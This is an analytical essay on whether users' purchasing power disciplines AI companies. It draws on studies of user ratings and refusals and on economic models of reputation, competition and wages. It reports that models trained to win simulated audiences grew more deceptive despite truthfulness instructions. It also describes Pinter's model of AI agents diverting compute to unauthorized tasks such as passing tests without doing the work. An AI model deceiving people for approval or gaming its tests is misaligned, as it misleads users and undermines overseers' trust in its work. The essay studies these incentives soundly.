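If user approval is an imperfect guide to quality, training a model to win it could make the model worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

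For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model with its own personality, read both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message. The trained model then competed against the original on material it hadn't seen, and a separate model checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

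The trained models usually won more often, and their messages usually became less honest. With the second method, the results included:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original | Harmful behavior measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
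| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model described the material as silicone, though the product description never mentioned it. The models lied more despite instructions to stay truthful.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to 48 posts per 1,000. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 26 per 1,000, and its social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the sales result by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, because those figures come from different training methods. The method with the 14% rise in deception gained 5.9 percentage points in sales, and the method with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise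 in deception.

Human participants in El and Zou's study also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%).

But nobody in the experiment received a product. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller, and a model trained on those reactions might learn to describe its products accurately. El and Zou's training rewarded only the first impression. It is therefore a fairly good model of users rating answers they never check, but a poor model of a market with repeat customers and obvious defects.

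### When users can check the work

Programming should be a more favorable case for user pressure. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), users compared two models' solutions after running both. To check the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the users' choices. One agreed with the users 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as the two programmers agreed with each other (83.2%).

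Being able to run the code didn't make users' preferences clearer, partly because people care about how readable the code is and how the finished program looks, as well as whether it works. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed the same data and found that 41% of pairs were so close to a tie that it would take more than 300 votes to tell them apart reliably. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare ordinary chatbot responses, only 17.6% of pairs were that close.

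Users' votes can even conflict with test results. *SWE-IF* (2025) points out that models' rankings in Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested snippets of code, have a weak or negative correlation with their scores on popular tests of whether code works. The tests may be at fault, since programmers have good reasons to prefer code that follows a project's conventions and changes no more than it needs to, which standard tests don't measure. But neither votes nor tests would necessarily reveal a security hole that nobody exploits until a year later.

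User pressure still works better for coding than for personal advice, because many coding mistakes eventually annoy the person who bought the tool, as Claude Code's did in 2026. Someone who gets flattering advice about a quarrel may lose a friend and never connect the loss to the advice.

### Do users punish caution?

Honest models sometimes have to admit they don't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI's answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were false but plausible. For most participants, the AI also refused to answer two or four of the questions.

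People were most satisfied with correct answers, which scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale. They also rated the false answers as less accurate. So users rewarded accuracy to some extent, even without checking the answers. But they were least satisfied with refusals, which scored between 1.2 and 1.9. By the study's averages, false answers scored about a point and a half higher than refusals.

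A company that trained its model only on ratings like these would teach it never to admit ignorance, because guessing would get more approval than refusing, even when the guess was certain to be wrong. Participants also didn't consider the model's other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused.

Explanations helped a little when the AI refused only twice. Satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information. With four refusals, explanations made no significant difference. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone deciding whether to take two medicines together might value an honest refusal much more than a paid volunteer answering a survey does.

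Users also dislike it when a model refuses a request it considers dangerous or unethical. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Models won 36% of comparisons when they responded normally and only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds.

It is harder to establish whether refusals make people leave, because people who ask risky questions may behave differently from other users even when they aren't refused. Models' responses are partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did next in the two cases to estimate the effect of the refusal itself.

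The study used public logs of conversations with 15 models, most of them now old. Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, there was no clear effect. Simple comparisons would have exaggerated the effect. For example, users of a model called Koala were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the difference was only about 3 points and could have been due to chance.

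Users who stay in the conversation after a refusal don't always accept it. In a sample from GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. And someone who ends a conversation may come back the next day, so these figures don't measure how many people cancel or switch.

There is little evidence of users actually switching models. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) includes interviews about mental health support, in which one participant described moving to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to help. This must happen to other people too, but one interview can't show how often. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT is better evidence that people will switch, but those users left over a military contract, not because the model was too cautious.

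### What spending rewards

The participants in these experiments weren't paying for an assistant, and people don't always spend money on what they rate highly. A subscriber may enjoy a flattering chatbot and still cancel because a rival writes better code. The 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants who chose the neutral or challenging version could also support a company that specialized in frankness, especially if they were the ones willing to pay.

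Still, the evidence broadly suggests that users' spending rewards models for writing working code, giving answers people can recognize as correct, and being pleasant and willing to help. It probably also rewards agreeing with users about as much as today's assistants do. But it gives companies little reason to make a model contradict a customer who is wrong, admit that it can't answer, or get something right that nobody will check. A company may have to accept lower ratings to be honest in these cases, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o.

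Spending is an even weaker guide when the harm falls on someone else. If a model refuses to help a subscriber harass a former partner, the refusal annoys the subscriber and benefits the former partner, who isn't a customer and may never hear about it. More purchasing power for users wouldn't fix this, since the subscriber's money rewards the company for helping with the harassment.

If users lost their purchasing power, companies would lose a reason both to flatter them and to serve them well. The loss would be larger in work like programming, where customers have been able to make companies fix a faulty product.

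## When does the threat of losing customers work?

An AI company can often make money by quietly making its service worse. For example, it could send many of its users' questions to a smaller model that costs less to run and makes more mistakes. Suppose the company would save $20 per user before it had to stop, but lose some customers.

Let p be the chance that a user notices the decline, and s the chance that a user who notices leaves. Let m be the yearly profit the company makes from each user, and T the number of years the user would otherwise have stayed. Each user who leaves costs the company m × T, and the chance of this happening is p × s. So a company that cares only about profit will leave its service alone if

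p × s × m × T > g,

where g is the one-off gain per user from making the service worse.

If 30% of users notice, half of those leave, and each would have brought in $100 a year for two more years, the company can expect to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 × 2 = $30 per user. That is more than the $20 it would save, so market discipline holds. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Case | p | s | m | T | Expected loss | Gain (g) | Does discipline hold? |
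|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | $100 | 2 | $30 | $20 | Yes |
| Users bring in less profit | 0.3 | 0.5 | $40 | 2 | $12 | $20 | No |
| Users bring in less profit, and the gain shrinks too | 0.3 | 0.5 | $40 | 2 | $12 | $8 | Yes |
| Few users leave | 0.3 | 0.05 | $100 | 2 | $3 | $20 | No |
| Few users notice | 0.05 | 0.5 | $100 | 2 | $5 | $20 | No |

These numbers are illustrative, and some are probably too high. AI subscribers' sensitivity to price implies a profit of a little over $4 a month, which would reduce the expected loss in the starting case to under $16. The assumed two-year stay is also long, since most new subscribers leave within a year.

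Purchasing power affects this calculation mainly through m. A fall in m weakens discipline only if g doesn't fall as much, which depends on where the gain comes from. An advertiser that pays the company to recommend its products will probably pay less to reach people who can't afford them, so g might fall to $8. But if the gain comes from saving money on computing, g stays at $20, because a poor person's question costs as much to answer as a rich person's.

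Many gains also recur every year. Say the company could earn an extra $10 a year from each remaining user by slanting its answers toward advertisers. In the starting case, 15% of users would leave. For each original user, the company would lose $15 a year in profit and gain $8.50 from those who stayed, so it wouldn't slant its answers. If each user brought in only $40 a year, it would lose $6 and still gain $8.50, so it would. Loyal users are no better protected here, because the longer a user stays, the longer the company also collects the extra $10.

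### Why discipline needs a profit margin

The condition simplifies an argument in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) about how firms can keep promises that no court enforces. The firms in their model care only about money. Their customers share information perfectly, so if a firm cheats one of them, they all know by the next period and never trust it again. This means p and s are both 1.

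Even then, the threat of losing customers can fail, because m may be zero. Under perfect competition, rivals push the price down to the cost of production. A firm then has no profit to lose when its customers leave, so it has no reason not to cheat them once and keep the savings. Customers expect this and won't pay for quality they can't check before buying. So nobody sells the better product, even though customers would pay what it costs to make if they could check its quality.

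Klein and Leffler's solution is a higher price, which gives the firm future profits to protect. The higher price also makes cheating more tempting, since a firm can charge it for a shoddy product. But a cheat collects that money only once, while an honest firm earns its premium every year. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if one year of it brings in more than 21 times an honest firm's yearly profit. Klein and Leffler quote an early version of this idea from Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious materials.

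Fierce price competition can therefore weaken market discipline even though it makes leaving easier. If new rivals raise s from 0.5 to 1 and cut m from $100 to $50, the expected loss is still $30. If they cut m to $10 instead, it falls to $6. Low AI prices save users money but may give companies less reason to protect their reputations.

A company that is losing money overall can still have a lot to lose when a customer leaves. For Klein and Leffler, the loss depends on how far the price exceeds the costs the firm could recover by putting its resources to other uses. When subscribers leave, an AI company can't recover what it spent on training a model, but it can rent out the chips that served them, or stop renting those chips. It therefore loses the whole difference between the subscription price and the cost of running the model. Klein and Leffler even see heavy spending on assets such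 as advertising as a reason to trust a firm, because the firm will have wasted that money if customers stop believing it.

Real customers don't share information perfectly. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating becomes more profitable when old customers forget and uninformed new ones keep arriving, so firms need a larger premium to stay honest. This is a problem in a market growing as fast as AI. But publicity can make up for most users' inattention. If only 2% of users notice a fault themselves, the expected loss at the starting values is $2. If a few of them publish their evidence and it reaches 40% of the others, p rises to about 0.41 and the expected loss to about $41, assuming readers react as strongly as the users who found the fault themselves.

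### Paying for repairs

In the examples so far, the company only had to leave a good service unchanged. It may also have to spend money to fix a fault it didn't intend. Suppose a repair costs $50 million and the company has 10 million users, or $5 per user. The repair pays if it prevents an expected loss of $30 or $12 per user, but not if it prevents a loss of only $3. If p is 0.05, the expected loss is $5 per user and the company breaks even.

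Repairing a model costs about the same however many people use it, so a large number of users can make up for how little money each one has. If a company would otherwise lose $12 from each of ten million users, or $120 million in total, a $50 million repair is worthwhile. The same repair isn't worthwhile to avoid losing $30 from each of one million richer users, because the total is only $30 million. People who bring the company no profit also benefit from the repair if they use the same model as everyone else.

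But the company might put the repaired model only in its expensive plan. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyzes a monopolist that sells several qualities of the same product. The monopolist knows roughly how tastes vary across the market but can't tell individual buyers apart, so it relies on buyers to sort themselves by choosing a version. An AI company that sells its models this way can repair the model for its most profitable users without repairing it for everyone.

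### Which customers have influence?

A company doesn't give all its customers' wishes equal weight, even when they all pay the same price. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence showed that a company with some power over its price chooses quality to suit its marginal customers, who are almost indifferent between buying and not buying. If it wants to keep them, it can raise the price after an improvement only by as much as the improvement is worth to them. So for a small improvement,

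company's extra revenue = number of customers × value to the marginal customer,

while

total benefit to users = number of customers × value to the average customer.

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 potential subscribers. It is worth $24 a month to 600 of them and $20 to the other 400. Leaving aside running costs, the company does best by charging $20, which brings in $20,000 a month. At $24, only 600 people would subscribe and the company would take in $14,400.

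The company could make the assistant's references more reliable for $2 per subscriber. This would be worth $5 a month to each of the 600 and $1 to each of the 400, or $3,400 in total, compared with a cost of $2,000. But the company leaves the references as they are, because it can raise its price by only $1 without losing the 400, so it would spend $2,000 to gain $1,000. It would do even worse if it charged the 600 the full $29 and let the 400 go.

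A company can also spend too much on something that marginal customers like. If a livelier voice costs $2 per subscriber and is worth $3 to each of the 400 but nothing to the 600, it costs $2,000 in total and is worth only $1,200. The company can still make an extra $1,000 by adding it and raising everyone's price to $23, which leaves the 600 paying more for a feature they don't want.

The users who care most about accuracy may have little influence if they find the assistant so useful that they would stay despite its errors. Their s in the discipline condition is then close to zero. Hirschman's quality-conscious customers left first because they had an acceptable alternative, and accuracy-minded users likewise gain influence when a rival offers a more accurate assistant.

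Spence's model assumes that customers know the quality of what they are buying. Sibly (2003) reformulated the model in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* and argued that economists had described consumers' preferences incompletely and overlooked some of the model's implications. The general point about marginal customers is useful, but we still need to know who they are. Companies have a strong reason to be accurate if the AI users closest to canceling are professionals who check everything, but a strong reason to favor quick, friendly answers if they are casual users who want those instead.

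### When buyers can't judge quality

Klein and Leffler wrote about products like hamburgers, whose quality buyers discover by trying them. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A driver may never find out whether the car needed the new part a mechanic installed. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it.

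Users often can't judge the AI advice they get. People who ask for a summary of a long contract usually want to avoid reading it, and someone who follows mediocre investment advice may do well in a rising market. In these cases p can be tiny. If it's 0.01 and the other values are as in the starting case, the expected loss is $1. For the expected loss to outweigh a $20 gain, m would have to exceed $2,000 a year, more than 20 times its value in the starting case.

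Rogerson (1981) studied reputation in markets where buyers may misjudge a product even after consuming it. Such mistakes can make buyers leave good firms as well as stay with bad ones. The threat of losing users therefore disciplines a company only to the extent that more of them leave when it behaves badly than when it behaves well.

Suppose a dishonest adviser loses 12% of its clients and an honest one loses 10%. If each client is worth $200 in future profit, dishonesty costs the adviser only $4 per client, because 10% would have left anyway. But if 12% of users leave a frank assistant and 10% leave a flattering one, frankness costs the company $4 per user, so it has a reason to make the assistant flatter people even if this saves no money. The experiments in which people preferred sycophantic models suggest that this could happen, although they didn't measure how many paying customers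 would leave.

MacLeod's survey of ways to enforce incomplete contracts concludes that the threat of losing repeat customers works much better for some goods and services than for others, and generally isn't the most efficient arrangement. People can often do better by tying pay to performance or improving the law. Both require someone to measure performance. This is difficult for credence goods, but one expert can measure it for millions of users who can't.

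### Competition between biased companies

Users might still get good advice through competition between AI companies, even if no company wants quite what its users want. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can happen when the companies are biased in different directions.

In their model, a user has to choose an action but lacks some information that the AI companies have. Each company has its own preferences about what the user does. It decides how its AI will respond in conversation and then can't change that, much as a real company releases a finished AI model. In one version, the user evaluates all the AIs and picks the one that leads to the best decisions.

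The result depends on an assumption about the "convex hull" of the companies' preferences, which is the set of all their possible weighted averages. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and U₁, U₂ and so on for how good it is for each company, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumption is that there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

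w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c

is always within some small distance ε of u(a, y). So the user's preferences have to be close to some mixture of the companies' preferences, but they needn't be close to those of any single company.

If this holds, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If ε is 0.05, for example, the user loses at most 0.1. This limit applies in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company could do better by changing only its own model.

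Collina and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. In a simple version with our own numbers, companies A and B each make one drug. Of 100 patients, 50 do better on A's drug and 50 on B's, but only the AI models can tell which. The right drug gives a patient 10 points of benefit and the wrong one gives 6. Each company counts the patients' total benefit, adds 3 points for every prescription of its own drug and subtracts 3 for every prescription of its rival's. The two biases cancel, so the average of the companies' preferences equals the patients' total benefit.

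At first, each company's model always recommends that company's drug, and the doctor happens to use A's model. The patients get 800 points, so A scores 800 + 300 = 1,100 and B scores 800 − 300 = 500. If B makes its model honest, the doctor switches to it. The patients then get 1,000 points, half of them take each drug, and B's score doubles to 1,000.

B could do better still by being only slightly more honest than A, but A could then win the doctor back by being slightly more honest than B. Whenever the chosen model gives some patients the wrong drug, at least one company would gain by offering an honest model, because honesty improves patients' results, which both companies value, and can't reduce both companies' shares of prescriptions at once. So the advice can't stay biased in equilibrium.

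The example works only because both companies care somewhat about the patients. If they cared only about sales, one company's gain would be the other's loss, and no weighted average of their preferences would favor giving patients the right drug. The example would also fail if both companies wanted doctors to prescribe drugs to people who would be better off without any. Every weighted average of their preferences would then contain that bias, so competition wouldn't remove it. AI companies may well share some such biases, such as wanting people to spend more time with their assistants.

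Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by giving one language model 100 differently worded prompts and treating each version as a separate provider. Compared with the best single version, the best weighted mixture cut the error by about half on ethical judgments and by more than 70% on movie ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single version on the movie ratings, so the weights matter a lot. These experiments show that a mixture can correct different models' mistakes, but rewording a prompt doesn't reproduce the commercial incentives that real companies share.

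The model also assumes that users know how useful each AI model will be to them, choose the best one and interpret its answers correctly, which many real users can't do. In terms of the discipline condition, users always notice a better alternative and always switch to it. The doctor in the example needs to know that B's AI model has become more honest, which may be hard to tell if the wrong drug works almost as well as the right one.

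### Personalized models

The original model has only one user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things, and finds that the outcome depends on whether companies can give each user a different AI model.

If different users can get different models, and a version of the mixture assumption holds for each user, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has the information the relevant companies share. But if every user has to get the same model, all of them can end up with useless advice.

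The paper shows this with an example of two companies and two users who need the same information. In a simple version, company 1 gets 1 point if user 1 makes the right decision and 2 points if user 2, not knowing what to do, plays it safe. Company 2's preferences are the reverse. If both companies say nothing useful, both users play it safe and each company gets 2 points. If each company offers everyone the same model, it can't tell its favored user the truth without also telling the other. Telling them both would gain the company 1 point and lose it 2, so both companies keep quiet.

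With personalized models, company 1 can inform user 1 without informing user 2, which raises its score from 2 to 3. Company 2 has the same incentive to inform user 2. When both companies inform their favored users, both users get what they need, but each company scores only 1, which is less than if both had kept the users uninformed.

### Would companies compete for users who can't pay?

Neither of these models contains prices, revenue or the cost of serving a user. In both, companies compete because they care what the user does after the conversation, and the user's actions affect them even if the user chose a different company's AI. For example, a drug company wants to advise a doctor so that the doctor will prescribe its drugs, whether or not the doctor pays for the advice.

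The extension to many users includes a weight, λ, for how much a company values a particular user's action. Every user must have at least one company whose λ is above zero and whose preferences count toward the mixture that matches the user's. The guarantee also gets weaker as λ shrinks, because part of the possible shortfall is

2 × ε_P × (the sum of w/λ over the companies in the mixture),

where ε_P measures how far the companies' preferences depart from a simple sum over separate users.

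Suppose two companies each have a w of 0.5, and ε_P is 0.01. If both have a λ of 0.5, this part of the shortfall is at most 0.04. If both have a λ of 0.01, the limit rises to 2. Users' results are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 2 guarantees nothing, although the user may still do well.

If ε_P is exactly zero, even a tiny λ is enough. A company that cares only slightly about a user will still compete to advise that user, because in the model advising costs nothing. In practice, it costs money. If answering someone's questions costs $5 a year and influencing that person's decisions is worth $2, no company will compete to advise them.

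A person who can't pay for an assistant might still attract companies that want to influence something other than spending. A political group could value an unemployed person's vote as much as anyone else's, but a retailer would have little reason to compete for the attention of someone who can't buy anything. We can't tell from the models which case would be more common.

Personalization may also be riskier for people without money than the theorem suggests. When everyone uses the same model, people who matter little to the company can benefit from fixes it makes for its best customers. Once the company can give each person a different model, it can limit those fixes to its best customers.

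### Falling wages and AI agents

A fall in wages could reduce m and weaken the discipline that comes from customers. But economists also use "market discipline" in a quite different sense, and a fall in wages can strengthen that kind of discipline. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing power to AI agents, which work with little supervision. An agent can divert some of this power to a task its owner didn't authorize, such as finding a way to pass a performance test without doing the work. It values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorized task.

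When agents divert more computing power, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers. Pinter assumes that the supply of labor is fixed, so wages fall until firms are willing to employ everyone. Cheaper labor then makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. For example, an agent may get 10 points for an hour of computing spent on cheating and 9 for an hour spent on real work. If lower wages raise the value of real work to 11, the agent switches to real work.

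This restraint works only if agents care about their firms' profits. Pinter also assumes that diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, and that such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores for cheating. If agents expect a lot of diversion, real work becomes less attractive to them and they divert more. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy could be in equilibrium with about 3%, 35% or 87% of computing power diverted. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied that only 1% to 7% would be diverted, but these estimates are guesses.

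One of Pinter's examples reduces the share of tasks that still need human labor from 65% to 55%, while holding the amount of AI capacity fixed. Wages fall by about 11%, output rises by about 5%, and the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%. Diversion falls because AI can do more of the tasks, which makes useful AI work more valuable. Lower wages don't explain the improvement, since the restraint from wages gets weaker in this example. If firms responded by installing more AI, the extra capacity could offset the fall in diversion.

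Pinter's model gives even less support for the conclusion that AI companies will treat their users better as wages fall, because no customer in it notices bad service and switches to another AI provider. Pinter suggests that future research add such switching as a separate source of discipline. Good behavior in the model also means only that agents do what their owners want. If a company wanted its agent to steer customers toward overpriced products, an agent that did so diligently wouldn't be diverting anything.

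Both effects could occur at once. Lower wages could make AI agents waste less of their owners' computing power and also reduce an AI company's expected annual profit per user from, say, $100 to $40. The company would then have more obedient agents but less reason to use them for its customers' benefit.

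## How could users lose purchasing power, and would their leverage go with it?

Most people can afford an AI subscription because someone pays them to work. If AI did the same work for less, employers would have less reason to pay them, and AI companies might have less reason to please them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. It notes that consumer spending has been around 70% of US GDP (the value of everything the country produces) and workers' pay around 60%. Companies mostly produce what consumers will pay for. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas can all earn a living by supplying it. Consumers, in turn, have money mainly because they do useful work. If AI replaces human workers, the money that used to pay them will by default go elsewhere,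 and consumers will have less influence over what companies produce.

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but wages still rose in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. An AI that can do almost any cognitive task could do the new work too.

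"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as they are now or get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP might grow quickly while a growing share of it goes to things like computing infrastructure for purposes that few people care about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies could stop making goods for people with so little to spend. Entertainment and some other things might still be plentiful because AI could produce them cheaply.

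Lower pay doesn't necessarily reduce consumer spending, because households also spend dividends, pensions, government benefits and borrowed money. This is how consumption can be a larger share of GDP than pay. If the profits from AI go to human shareholders, people will still decide how to spend them, although that group may be much smaller. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems control much of the spending. That is more speculative, but ordinary users could lose their influence over AI companies even if it never happens.

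### Have incomes started to fall?

Workers' share of US income is at a record low, but average pay is still rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a labor share of 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% after inflation, so an hour of work bought slightly more, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Businesses used as many hours of labor in the third quarter as in the second, so there was no sign of sudden mass unemployment.

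Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter on a broader Commerce Department measure, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. These two figures and the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use come from different methods, so the gaps between them don't measure a decline.

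None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other influences on pay. The labor share was already falling in the 2000s, long before companies could use AI to do office work. A rising average can also hide pay cuts that AI has already caused. The data show that workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises, but not that AI has lowered ordinary incomes.

There are also early signs that spending is shifting from consumption toward investment. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Private investment contributed 1.35 percentage points of that growth and consumer spending only 0.37, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate*. Ignoring changes in prices, a quarter like that would lower a 70% consumption share of GDP to about 69.7%. That is a tiny change, and investment includes houses and factories as well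 as data centers. But ten years of such quarters would lower the share by about 10 percentage points.

### What would happen to wages?

Economists who study wages under advanced AI reach very different conclusions, mostly because they disagree about what would stay scarce.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The economy needs every kind of task, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

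In this model, wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and enough machines to do the work of 300 people. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those tasks gets machines equal to five workers, while the other 40 tasks get only 2.5 workers each. Human labor is scarce, so people earn more than machines would for the same amount of work.

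Now suppose machines can do 80 of the tasks. If the economy spreads its workers and machines evenly across the tasks, each task gets the equivalent of four workers, so the 20 remaining tasks need only 80 people. The other 20 people have to compete with machines. Since employers can replace any expensive worker with one of these 20, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. If the economy then builds enough machines to do the work of 900 people, each task gets the equivalent of ten workers. The 20 remaining tasks could then use 200 people, but there are only 100, so wages rise again.

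Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of machines and other capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- Human tasks have no maximum complexity, and machines automate a steady fraction of them each year. Wages rise forever.
- Human tasks do have a maximum complexity, and machines reach it within 20 years. Wages grow for a while and then collapse.
- The same thing happens within five years.
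- Machines automate many tasks quickly but leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital.

In this model, wages collapse if machines can do everything, no matter how much people save. Society could prevent that by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for humans.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, but concludes that workers as a group will earn at least as much as before. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, argues that people will earn at most the cost of the computing that could replace them. If it takes $50,000 of computing a year to do a therapist's job, a clinic won't pay a therapist more than that. But the therapist's work is still worth something, because it frees that computing for other valuable uses.

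Total wages don't fall because a representative group of workers could, in principle, move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what it produced before. If the group earned less in the AI economy than it could produce in the zone, moving it there would increase total output. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, no such improvement is possible, so the group's total wages must be at least as high as before.

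Workers' share of income still falls toward zero. Suppose all the world's workers can do as much as 100 units of computing, and each unit earns the same whether a person or a machine supplies it. With 100 units of machine computing, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although their total pay hasn't changed. Restrepo's guarantee also applies only to workers' total pay, so particular workers can lose a lot. If people with a rare skill are well paid because machines can't do an essential task, their wages will drop once machines can.

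Barnett, who expects market forces to shape AI's values, is much more pessimistic about what ordinary people will be able to earn. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that production also needs resources like land and energy, which investment can't expand without limit. A simple version of the economy is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor (including AIs that can replace people), K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker would add to output:

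wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

If a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a tenfold increase in both labor and capital, with land fixed, multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.4) × 10^0.3, or about 0.79, a 21% fall. A thousandfold increase halves it. Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and once progress slows, more AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

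In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would starve and the survivors could then demand higher wages. If AIs can do the same work and cost less to run than a person costs to feed, wages could stay below that level. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity.

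Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about land, energy and other resources that are hard to expand. People in Restrepo's zone without AI would need farmland, and if a data center could pay more for it, they might not be able to afford it. Restrepo accepts that the argument for stable wages fails in this case, but expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources. Restrepo also shows that the total of wages and income from scarce resources wouldn't fall, though this is more reassuring to people who own land than to people who rent it.

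Other economists doubt that labor's share of income will fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that physical tasks remain much more expensive to automate than cognitive ones, and finds that workers can then keep a positive share even if computing grows without limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check AI's work and take responsibility for it. Either claim could be true for a long time. But a positive share may be small, and most of it could go to relatively few people with the right skills.

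If machines learn to do every task and their number keeps growing, all three main models imply that wages will become a small share of total income. Their results differ on whether workers will be able to buy less than they can today, so a relative loss of purchasing power is easier to predict than an absolute loss.

### Four ways incomes could change

Users' leverage depends on their wages, their other income, how much everyone else spends and the price of AI. Suppose an AI provider has a million users, each with an income of $40,000. Each pays $240 a year for a subscription, and the company spends $180 of that on computing, so it makes $60 per user. Businesses and governments also spend $160 million a year with the company. The table shows four ways this could change.

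| Case | Subscribers | Yearly profit per subscriber | Revenue from users | Revenue from other buyers | Users' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | $60 | $240 million | $160 million | 60% |
| Wages fall without transfers | 200,000 | $60 | $48 million | $160 million | 23% |
| Transfers replace wages | 1,000,000 | $60 | $240 million | $160 million | 60% |
| Other buyers' spending grows faster | 1,000,000 | $60 | $240 million | $2,160 million | 10% |
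| Wages fall, but AI becomes very cheap | 1,000,000 | $3 | $12 million | $160 million | 7% |

If incomes fall to $10,000 and nothing replaces the lost wages, users lose both absolute and relative purchasing power. In the example, 80% of them cancel because they need the money for food and rent. The company has as much reason as before to keep each remaining subscriber, but it now makes only $12 million a year from them, down from $60 million from all users, so it has less reason to pay for improvements that only they want. The 800,000 who left can no longer threaten to cancel. The company could win some of them back with a cheaper plan, but it would make less money from each.

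If cash transfers bring everyone's income back to $40,000, users keep their absolute purchasing power and, in the table, all their leverage. A company loses the same revenue when someone cancels a subscription, whether they paid for it with a basic income or wages. This is less true of AI credits, since the issuer may decide where people can use them.

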